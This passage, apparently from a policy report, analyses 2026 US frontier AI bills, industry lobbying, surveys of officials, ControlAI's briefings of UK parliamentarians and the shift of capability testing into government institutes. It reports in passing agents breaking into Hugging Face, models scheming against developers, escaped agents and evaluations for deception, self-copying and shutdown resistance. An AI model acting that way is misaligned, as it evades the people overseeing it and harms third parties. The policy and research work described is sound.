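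Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that 11 AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

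In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating a safety bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. People close to the talks called it the only realistic chance of a safety law before the midterm elections. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) reports that the senators' main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) expected the bill within about a week.

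*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws. On September 16, more than a dozen groups, from Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, and opposing any trade of strong state laws for weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026). Congress did not pass a law before the elections.

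Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further. Their bill, unveiled on September 23, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Sanders had also planned a broader pause in AI development. A pause would avoid having to decide which models are safe enough, but it would restrict companies the most and has the least support from a president who wants American developers to go faster. It may still help the other bills, because licensing looks moderate compared with a ban.

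### Companies ask for mandatory rules

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and emailed congressional offices urging them to act. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, also supported global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities" (quoted by LaCasse). The company had asked for licensing in 2023 but warned against prior approval in 2025. Its renewed call for binding rules came two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

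Microsoft's position changed less. It had supported licensing in 2023, when its president, Brad Smith, testified on the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* called for government testing of the most advanced models before release that would be "mandatory under the rule of law". It also called for limits on autonomous AI research that tighten as systems become more capable and independent, and for legal authority, prepared in advance, to restrict access to computing power.

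One reason for the turn is that having no law had become worse for developers. Until June, it meant that a company could release what it liked. Then Commerce Secretary Lutnick used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline. Even a developer that dislikes regulation might well prefer a statute to more interventions like this. LawAI argues that the government improvised with powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process, and that Congress should fix this.

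People who want a law can still disagree about how strong it should be. In October *Politico* obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The draft would also override some state laws and let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

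Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this might make it legally harder than before to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic called the proposals sensible and said it had advocated them openly since June. It had a fair reason to want narrow grounds, because it had just lost two products to an order with no published criteria. But "imminent" is a poor test for a model with public weights, because the danger may be foreseeable months before anyone uses the model to cause harm, and by the time it is imminent, nobody can recall the weights.

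The industry was also spending on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It favoured a single national framework with light regulation, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, had co-founded the rival network with a former Republican congressman.

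Brockman was thus funding opponents of state safety laws while his company asked Congress for national ones. The two positions are compatible if the national law is weak or replaces state laws, which is why safety groups were suspicious. The effect of the money is hard to measure because the frontier bills never got a floor vote, which would have shown who changed sides. Democrats won the midterm elections in November and take control of Congress in January. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expect AI spending in the 2028 campaign to far exceed that of 2026.

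### Three bills with power to block

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three serious frontier AI bills. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and released a discussion draft on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

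| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Regulator | A new one in the Commerce Department | A new one in the Commerce Department | A new one in the Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
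| What a model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standard | The regulator, which must approve it | Safety standards set by the government |
| Power to block | The government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | The commerce secretary can block a release |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Automated AI research | No direct limit | No direct limit | CAISI can limit the pace of development and require human oversight |

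MONITOR is the only one of the three with full licensing, close to what Altman proposed in 2023. The difference between a licence and a power to block matters most when the regulator is short of staff, because a model that needs a licence can't go ahead until officials have finished, while one that they can only block goes ahead unless they find a problem in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about a proposal for mandatory federal testing that would let developers release a model if the testers missed their deadline. Such a rule is only as strong as the testing agency, and CAISI, now CAISSI, is short of money.

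The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows in more detail how private verifiers could work. It defines a "large" developer as one that, over three years, took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also be assessed by a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the fault and the developer had ignored its advice.

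The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports licensed private verifiers because specialists can update their methods faster than legislators can amend technical standards. The threat of losing a licence also gives a verifier some reason to be strict. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testers might work more quickly and independently than a private industry that doesn't exist yet, since only about five companies are at the frontier. SAFE uses government testers, though Schiff himself had written in September that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

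FRONTIER's July text defined protection as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass despite a considerable chance of disaster, and the people bearing the risk might not be the ones who benefited. Officials could also raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, although cheaper training will put dangerous capabilities within reach of smaller developers. The bill did improve on California's SB 53 in how it treated incidents. It counted any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

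The July bill already allowed emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company that built it, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill also barred states from passing new laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. The revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call it a remarkable political shift that none of the three bills has such a clause, since every major proposal from June to October had one.

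SAFE goes furthest on AI systems that build their successors. Through CAISI, the government could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or the resources it puts into development, such as computing power. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would effectively let it ban fully automated AI research. In October, ARI had proposed a milder first step, that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Officials would need that information before they could set a sensible limit.

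The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an escaped agent damaged a company's servers, for example, the company would have clearer grounds to sue than it has now. Liability could influence developers even when no inspector is present, although damages are of little use against a catastrophe whose costs exceed what the developer could pay.

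### Eighteen months

Most of SAFE would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in the summer of 2027, most duties would begin around January 2029, when the next president takes office. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can finish was doubling every five months. At that rate, it would grow roughly twelvefold in those 18 months.

The government might simply miss a shorter deadline. Biden's Commerce Department never finished its permanent reporting rule, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses partly because technical standards were late. SAFE requires more of the government than either, since the government would need evaluators who can work inside frontier companies. The July FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write its main rules and developers a year to publish frameworks and have their first audit, even though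 it left most of the testing to others.

SAFE would give the commerce secretary its emergency powers almost at once, which covers part of the gap. But the secretary can only halt a model he knows is dangerous, and until the evaluators are in place he would depend on what developers choose to tell him. Incident reporting needs neither new standards nor a large staff, so Congress could reasonably require it within months and keep the longer timetable for the rest.

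### Whether any of them can pass

None of the three will pass in its present form this year. Bills expire when this Congress ends on January 3, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Beyer's side was still asking for comments on SAFE in November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

The new Congress will be more favourable. Democrats will choose which bills reach the floor, and some of the largest companies have publicly asked for binding rules. The incidents have also given members a shared example of what they want to prevent, whereas in 2023 a senator worried about runaway AI had to rely on a witness's speculation. Maloy's support shows that a Republican can accept such a bill when it leaves her state free to act. She said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards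 of their own".

But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto any that pass. Trump still opposed new AI rules in September. Obernolte's absence from the new FRONTIER Act suggests how hard it will be to win over Republicans and industry without offering pre-emption of state laws. Sponsors of the July bill had promoted it as "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*), whereas the new bill would set a federal minimum and let California add more.

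All three bills also pose a problem for Democrats, because they would give the Commerce Department power over model releases while Trump controls it. The commerce secretary has already shut down the models of a company that was fighting the administration in court. Strict criteria and a quick appeal would reduce the chance of abuse, but they would also make it easier for a developer to delay a justified order.

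The committees could again get in one another's way. Before the elections, House Democrats were considering a select committee on AI, a temporary body with power to demand documents and testimony. LaCasse reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, was open to it, but that Democrats on committees already responsible for AI might resist. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that seemingly minor disagreements over definitions and scope have often blocked legislation.

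Congress is most likely to require incident reports and outside audits. OpenAI, Microsoft and the safety groups all support some form of binding oversight, and the six companies in the White House accord have already promised to hire auditors, so a law would mostly add penalties for breaking those promises. A power to block models would be harder to pass, although the administration has already used such a power without asking Congress. Trump might accept a statute that confirmed the power, but the sponsors would want to limit how he could use it.

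## What lawmakers and security officials believe, and what changes their minds

Whether Congress passes any of its frontier AI bills depends partly on what its members believe, but there is little direct evidence of their beliefs. A January 2026 blog post scored members' public statements, and a think tank later surveyed people who work in national security. The evidence on what changes officials' minds is weaker. Most of it comes from ControlAI, the group that drafted Britain's superintelligence bill. ControlAI has briefed hundreds of lawmakers and publishes its own count of how many it persuaded.

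### What members of Congress say

For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blogger spent about $300 having one AI model search the web for public statements on AI by every member of Congress. A second model scored each member on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much they worried about a risk to humanity as a whole, and how far competition with China drove their views.

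Roughly 20 members of Congress took AGI seriously. The search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 others, more than a quarter of all members. Interest in AGI did not follow party lines, although the members most worried about humanity's survival were mostly Democrats.

Lawmakers who take AGI seriously do not necessarily want to restrain it. The post names 21 members and describes seven of them as worried mainly or only about losing a race to China. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if America fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". A member who thinks this way has a reason to oppose anything that slows American developers, and would have a stronger one if they became more convinced that AGI is near.

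Three of the most concerned members have some technical training. Bill Foster programmed neural networks at a physics laboratory in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. Their training may have made them concerned, but members may also seek training because they are already concerned.

The blogger checked some of the scores and found them reasonable but noisy. The bigger problem, according to a commenter who works in politics, is that a politician can express concern about an issue and then vote against every bill that addresses it. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a member with no quotes may think the risk is absurd or may never have discussed it in public.

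Later events offer a rough check on the list. Beyer and Bernie Sanders, who are both on it, sponsored two of the strongest bills of 2026, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal already had one. But Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and Adam Schiff, who are not on the list, also led frontier AI bills. The search may have missed their views, or Anthropic's Mythos announcement in April may have changed them. A member can also support such a bill out of fear of cyberattacks, without expecting AGI.

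Nine days after that announcement, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), catastrophe was one worry among many, and members also brought up fake pornography, energy use, federal workers' use of chatbots and models that might block lethal military action. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican who is not among the 21, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Eric Burlison, who is among them, praised the industry and asked how a district could attract AI firms. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, feared disaster but had no faith that Congress would put guardrails in place.

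### What security practitioners believe

The best survey of officials is in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology. Of the 350 people invited, 111 completed it between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, typically for about ten years, and many had worked at the Pentagon, the State Department or the White House.

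| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When will AI match human knowledge and intelligence in all domains? | Median 2032; 80% expected it by 2035 |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or more; most put it lower |
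| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most respondents put it below 1% |
| Should policy favour speed or safety? | 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed |

These numbers are high for people who were mostly not AI researchers. But the median of 33% is hard to interpret, because "outside human control" could mean an agent that somebody shuts down after a week or humans permanently losing power over machines. Far fewer respondents expected mass deaths, so many of them probably had the milder event in mind. The survey closed six days before OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face break-in, so it cannot measure how the summer's incidents affected opinion.

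In the foreword, the institute's chief executive and a retired general write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. But that majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave usable answers about both the risk and the acceptable level, or about 34 people, fewer than a third of the whole sample. Another 24% said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level.

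The sample is the main weakness, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. They recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people who already considered AI important were more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, supported the project. More than 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are best seen as the security establishment's AI specialists. An ordinary colonel or diplomat may have no opinion on loss of control.

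The respondents widely agreed that the security community underestimated the pace of AI progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Many also said the government lacked the expertise to check companies' claims.

The near-even split between speed and safety may be the most useful finding for policy, because it shows that officials can share campaigners' estimate of the danger and still reject their remedy. People who saw a sizeable chance of losing control of AI did not, as a group, want to slow down much. They were more cautious on specifics. Only 10% would give priority to developing systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is what the leading companies are trying to build.

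### How ControlAI won and ran its meetings

ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians in the autumn of 2024, with no contacts in Parliament. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, the adviser who led the work, gives the most detailed account of its method. She first approached people with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, so she began sending unsolicited emails and following up relentlessly. At the end of a meeting, she tried to ask for the name of a colleague who might be interested.

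More people accepted a briefing than she had expected. An MP has perhaps three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, so a 45-minute briefing was an easy way to learn about an unfamiliar subject. She estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT.

García Martínez avoided asserting on her own authority that AI might cause human extinction, because listeners would ask how. Instead, she showed them the 2023 public statement on extinction risk and let them read the names of the scientists and company heads who had signed it. She then explained that developers train AI models rather than writing them line by line, and so do not fully understand how they work. She described experiments in which models had schemed against their developers, and pointed out that the makers of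 bridges, medicines and aircraft must prove that their products are safe. Polls and newspaper articles helped to show that voters cared. Finally, she asked her listeners to support ControlAI's campaign statement.

Parliamentarians and their staff raised several objections:

- Technology executives might be exaggerating the danger to attract investors. She replied that independent scientists gave the same warning, and that some employees had risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out.
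- A company's board would stop a dangerous project. She asked whether boards always prevent harm.
- Governments had failed to remove videos of suicides from the internet, so they had no hope of managing AI. She took this as a reason to act before a technology spreads.
- AI was unimpressive. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones".

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes a parliamentarian who interrupted to ask what he or she could do. The question changed her approach, and she writes that she has since tried to bring up practical next steps earlier. A politician can do little with a problem that arrives without a proposal, a difficulty Kingdon would have recognised.

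### From no supporters to 125

The first supporters were the hardest to win. Staff and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", and the first to sign could not point to colleagues who already had. After about ten signatures, the total grew steadily with the number of briefings. García Martínez reports that winning support became easier at 40 to 50 signatures, because supporters introduced their colleagues and more constituents wrote to their MPs. The total passed 100 by December 2025 and reached 125 in early May 2026. In late July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put it at more than 125.

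*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) shows that the share of people who signed after a briefing also rose, from about one in three in May 2025 to about one in two. This fits the idea that each signature made the next one less risky, but AI becoming more alarming could also explain the rise. García Martínez mentions the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

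She also writes that the message was spreading "faster and faster". That may be true of debates and newspaper articles, but signatures came more slowly. ControlAI gained about eight a month until it reached 100, and at most about five a month between then and May. The easiest people to persuade had probably signed already, and by then the group was also spending time on legislation.

The statement calls for less than the campaign's reputation suggests. It begins by saying that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority. It then says that specialised AI is beneficial, but that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It ends by calling on Britain to keep the promise of binding regulation made in Labour's 2024 manifesto. A Labour MP could therefore sign without opposing party policy, and no signatory was endorsing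 a ban.

Supporters therefore want different things. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer leading the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that AI could pose an existential threat. But she also complained that Britain was falling behind in AI development, and wanted serious investment in British AI as well as guardrails.

### How much of this was ControlAI's doing

lgonza and a co-author wrote the fullest evaluation of ControlAI's campaign, comparing it with eight other British campaigns. They calculate that ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three staff working on Parliament. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year with well-connected founders and a sympathetic press. Zero Hour, a small climate campaign, recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year.

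The evaluation isn't really independent. Its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They disclose this and let ControlAI comment on a draft. Their figures for the campaign come from ControlAI's report, its website and its staff.

The comparison also depends on choices that favour ControlAI. The evaluators count from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to that September. Counting from then would lower the rate to about 75 a year. The People's Pledge counted only MPs, while ControlAI's 125 included fewer than 50 MPs, about as many peers, and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. That is still a respectable result for three people working on a subject most MPs had barely heard of.

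The rate of one in two is weaker evidence of persuasion than it appears. ControlAI wrote to lawmakers generally, and those who thought the subject was silly could ignore the email, so the rate covers only people willing to spend 45 minutes on AI risk. Some of them might have signed without a briefing, and many signatures seem to have come without one. lgonza gives a conversion rate of 48.5% and just over 160 meetings, which would produce about 80 signatures and leave some 45 unexplained. Those may have come from people who signed by email or before a meeting began, whom the rate excludes.

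The evidence that ControlAI's briefings helped is reasonable but circumstantial, because there was no comparison group. ControlAI could have created one by choosing at random which parliamentarians to invite first, then comparing the two groups' speeches and signatures before inviting the rest. Still, when the campaign began, the evaluators could find only one serving legislator anywhere, Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction risk. More than a hundred British politicians signed one within eighteen months, which seems very unlikely to have happened if nobody had asked them.

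### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured opinions before and after an attempt at persuasion, which ControlAI did not do. It surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, asking how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Between the two surveys, Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, partly with counterarguments, and audience members asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

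The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose by only six percentage points, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

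The speaker helped write the study, no comparison group heard a different talk, and nobody polled the audience again a month later. Some people may also have given the answer they thought was expected, although the poll was anonymous.

This audience is especially weak evidence about officials. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate before the event started was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. They could also change their answers on a phone without consequences, whereas a legislator who changes position in public may have to defend it to voters, party leaders and local employers.

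The pattern among newcomers may still apply to parliamentarians, because most of those ControlAI briefed were newcomers too. If it does, a first briefing can change their opinions quite easily, but the next briefing, from a technology company, might change them back.

### Where people drop out

A politician can know about a risk, say it is worrying, publicly commit to a position, and try to change the law. Campaigners tend to count any of these steps as progress, but far fewer politicians reach the last than the first.

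| | UK Parliament and devolved legislatures | US Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | ControlAI held more than 160 meetings | About 20 members took AGI seriously in January 2026 |
| Stated concern | ControlAI's briefings led to 20 public statements on extinction risk | 14 of the 21 named members showed at least some possible concern about safety |
| Public commitment | 125 signed ControlAI's statement | No comparable count |
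| Legislative action | 11 MPs sponsored the "kill switch" amendment; more than 70 MPs and peers backed a ban | Several frontier AI bills, but no floor votes on them |

In Britain, most parliamentarians never took a meeting, so more were lost before the awareness stage than at any later one. Those who did take a meeting did not move through the stages in order. Far more of them signed a statement than spoke about extinction in their own words, probably because signing is quicker and they do it alongside others.

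Most of the support seems to have survived the step from signing a call for regulation to backing legislation for a ban, which is a much bigger request. Stan's figure of more than 70 supporters for the ban is best compared with the 93 signatories who sat at Westminster, not with all 125. However, the two groups may not contain the same people, and the request for a ban came after the summer's incidents, which may have brought in new supporters.

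None of this has produced a law, and Burnham's government declined to back the ban. ControlAI had mostly briefed people who could not make that decision. Between late 2024 and late 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and companies or other supporters of the technology, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry representatives outnumbered all others by almost nine to one.

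## How expert advisers shape the options

A politician who accepts that AI might cause a catastrophe still has to decide what to do, and usually chooses from a few proposals that others have written. Expert advisers influence that choice by defining the problem, having a remedy ready when officials want one, and supplying the staff and draft text that turn the remedy into policy. They also tend to favour remedies based on something they can measure. Testing models for dangerous capabilities is the clearest example, because it went from a research paper to a government institute in about six months.

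### Defining the problem

The way an adviser describes a danger makes some remedies look sensible and others irrelevant. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three statements of belief about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes AI as a threat to human survival and wants governments to halt or strictly control its development. The investor Marc Andreessen describes it as an engine of growth and treats regulation as the obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute describes harm to marginalised communities and wants people to be able to refuse a harmful system.

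Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such accounts narrow the policies governments consider. Three manifestos can show how a remedy follows from a definition, but not that officials adopted either one. Events in Washington in 2026 are better evidence. Trump's officials first took AI seriously as a threat to banks' computers, and the benchmark in their June order measures only cyber capabilities.

### From a research paper to an institute

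In May 2023, the month Sunak met the heads of three AI companies, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed two kinds of test. The first would show whether a model could do extreme harm, for example by exploiting software flaws, helping to obtain weapons or copying itself onto other computers. The second would show whether the model tended to use such abilities harmfully, for example by resisting shutdown. The paper defined extreme harm as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers already tested models for bias and toxic language, but there were few tests for harm of that size.

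Thirteen of the 21 people who wrote the paper worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies Sunak met. Several of the 21 soon advised governments. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano joined the British taskforce's advisory board. Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, became AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. The plans AISI published that autumn included tests for deception, self-copying, cyberattacks and help with weapons, all of which were in the paper. Because some of the same people were involved, this is better evidence of influence than similar lists alone, which would be weak evidence.

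Testing also suited officials. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) records a discussion in which researchers attributed the AI safety community's success to tests with quantifiable results and to proposals that governments could add to existing rules. A minister could fund tests without first deciding which experts were right about the risk of extinction.

Governments adopted only part of the proposal, however.

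| Proposed in May 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | AISI and CAISSI do this, and the NSA measures cyber capabilities |
| Test whether a model tends to use them harmfully | AISI studies deception and resistance to control; the NSA's benchmark does not cover them |
| Test during training, and delay or pause it after worrying results | No government has said which result obliges a developer to stop |
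| Possibly require an auditor or regulator to approve risky training | No government requires this |
| Possibly set a minimum period for testing before release | The United States has a maximum of 30 days, and only if the developer agrees |
| Report results to outsiders | California and the EU require some reports from developers |

The tests were supposed to inform decisions about whether to train or release a model. Governments adopted the testing but left most of those decisions to the companies.

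### What testing displaced

The main rival option was licensing, which *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed in July alongside tests for dangerous capabilities. In August, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) gave British policymakers a longer list of options in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*. They recommended exploring licensing, registration and liability, and collecting reports of AI incidents. They also wanted the government to specify where in critical infrastructure nobody should use autonomous agents, and gave the power supply and the nuclear deterrent as examples.

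Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin, who wrote that guide with three others, had also worked on the testing paper, so they evidently did not regard testing as a substitute for law. Ministers chose the item that needed no bill and that the companies would accept. A new institute probably also reduced the pressure for anything stronger, since ministers could point to it when asked what they were doing. But testing does not fully explain the lack of stronger measures. In the US Congress, licensing ran into disputes over committees and lobbying, and would have done so without any institute.

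Shevlane and colleagues left out "structural risks", which depend on how AI interacts with society and the economy, because examining a model reveals little about them. That was a reasonable limit for a paper, but if a government relies mainly on testing, no institution may be responsible for dangers that tests don't detect. Janjeva and colleagues had wanted the government to track job losses and the pace of AI development as well.

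Testing before release misses other dangers too. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that some risks appear only once companies and agencies are using a system.

### Staff and drafts

Think tanks and fellowship schemes influence policy partly by training the people who make it. GovAI, a research organisation founded ten years ago and now based in London, is one of the largest. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice its spending the year before. It received about 18,000 applications for three-month fellowships and hosted either 74 or 81 fellows (its own counts differ). A year after their fellowships, about 60% of fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance, at places including AISI, think tanks and AI companies. GovAI also lent staff to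 the British technology ministry and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

GovAI works for both companies and regulators. Its researchers gave AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks. Markus Anderljung, another co-writer of the testing paper, was a vice-chair for the EU's Code of Practice, which tells companies how to write such frameworks. This lets a small group spread its ideas, including any mistakes, very efficiently. GovAI's researchers have also criticised company practices, such as letting a developer weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a risky model.

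Nitarshan Rajkumar's career shows how small the world of expert advisers is. He worked for the British government and helped lead the drafting of the EU Code, and by November 2025 he was working on international policy at Anthropic. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of the field by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who found a close-knit community that relied heavily on trust and reputation and had outsized influence on policy. They warned of a monoculture, in which people who share a background also share blind spots.

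In Washington, the Horizon Institute places fellows with technical knowledge in government offices. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, a Horizon representative says someone had compared the work to a dating app, because technologists and government hiring managers have mutual interests but don't find each other. A small congressional office gains a specialist this way, and the fellow may be present when a member asks what a bill should contain.

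Experts shape policy most directly by drafting it. They can decide how a measure works, but politicians usually decide how strict it is. RAND helped write Biden's executive order, yet the order left out the independent assessments that one of RAND's scientists had proposed. Oppenheimer's panel wrote much of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan but had no say in Baruch's changes to it.

### An open report and secret advice

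The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, is academic scientists' most formal route to advising governments. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 expert contributors, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The independent experts who write the report control its content. The *Second Key Update* (2025) states that the panel gives only technical feedback and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy.

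Political scientists distinguish between two roles for experts. An honest broker widens a government's choices by presenting diverse evidence, while an issue advocate uses evidence to promote one policy. The report fits the first role because it sets out the dangers of both acting early and waiting, and leaves the choice to officials. It calls this problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may become stuck with measures that don't work, and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

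Bengio, who chairs the report, has also been an advocate. He supported California's SB 1047, led a group of drafters for the EU Code and now co-chairs a UN scientific panel, which released a preliminary report in July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His advocacy gives governments that dislike the policies he supports an easy excuse to ignore the report he chairs. A scientist may reasonably hold such views and still summarise the evidence fairly, though, and the report's 100 contributors limit his control over what it says.

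The report's political influence has been uneven. The first edition came out just before the Paris summit. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the organisers relegated discussion of it to a back room. The United States declined to back the second edition. But a Chinese foreign-policy think tank cited the report when it argued for taking AI risk seriously, and it might have been slower to cite a purely American document.

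Security agencies can influence decisions much more directly. The director of Britain's GCHQ sat on the taskforce's advisory board, and the head of the NSA decides which American models count as covered frontier models. Agency staff can examine intelligence on hostile states, which university scientists never see. Outsiders cannot check their judgment, since the NSA's threshold is classified. The agencies' expertise in cyberattacks may help explain why governments have acted on that danger first.

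### What companies contribute

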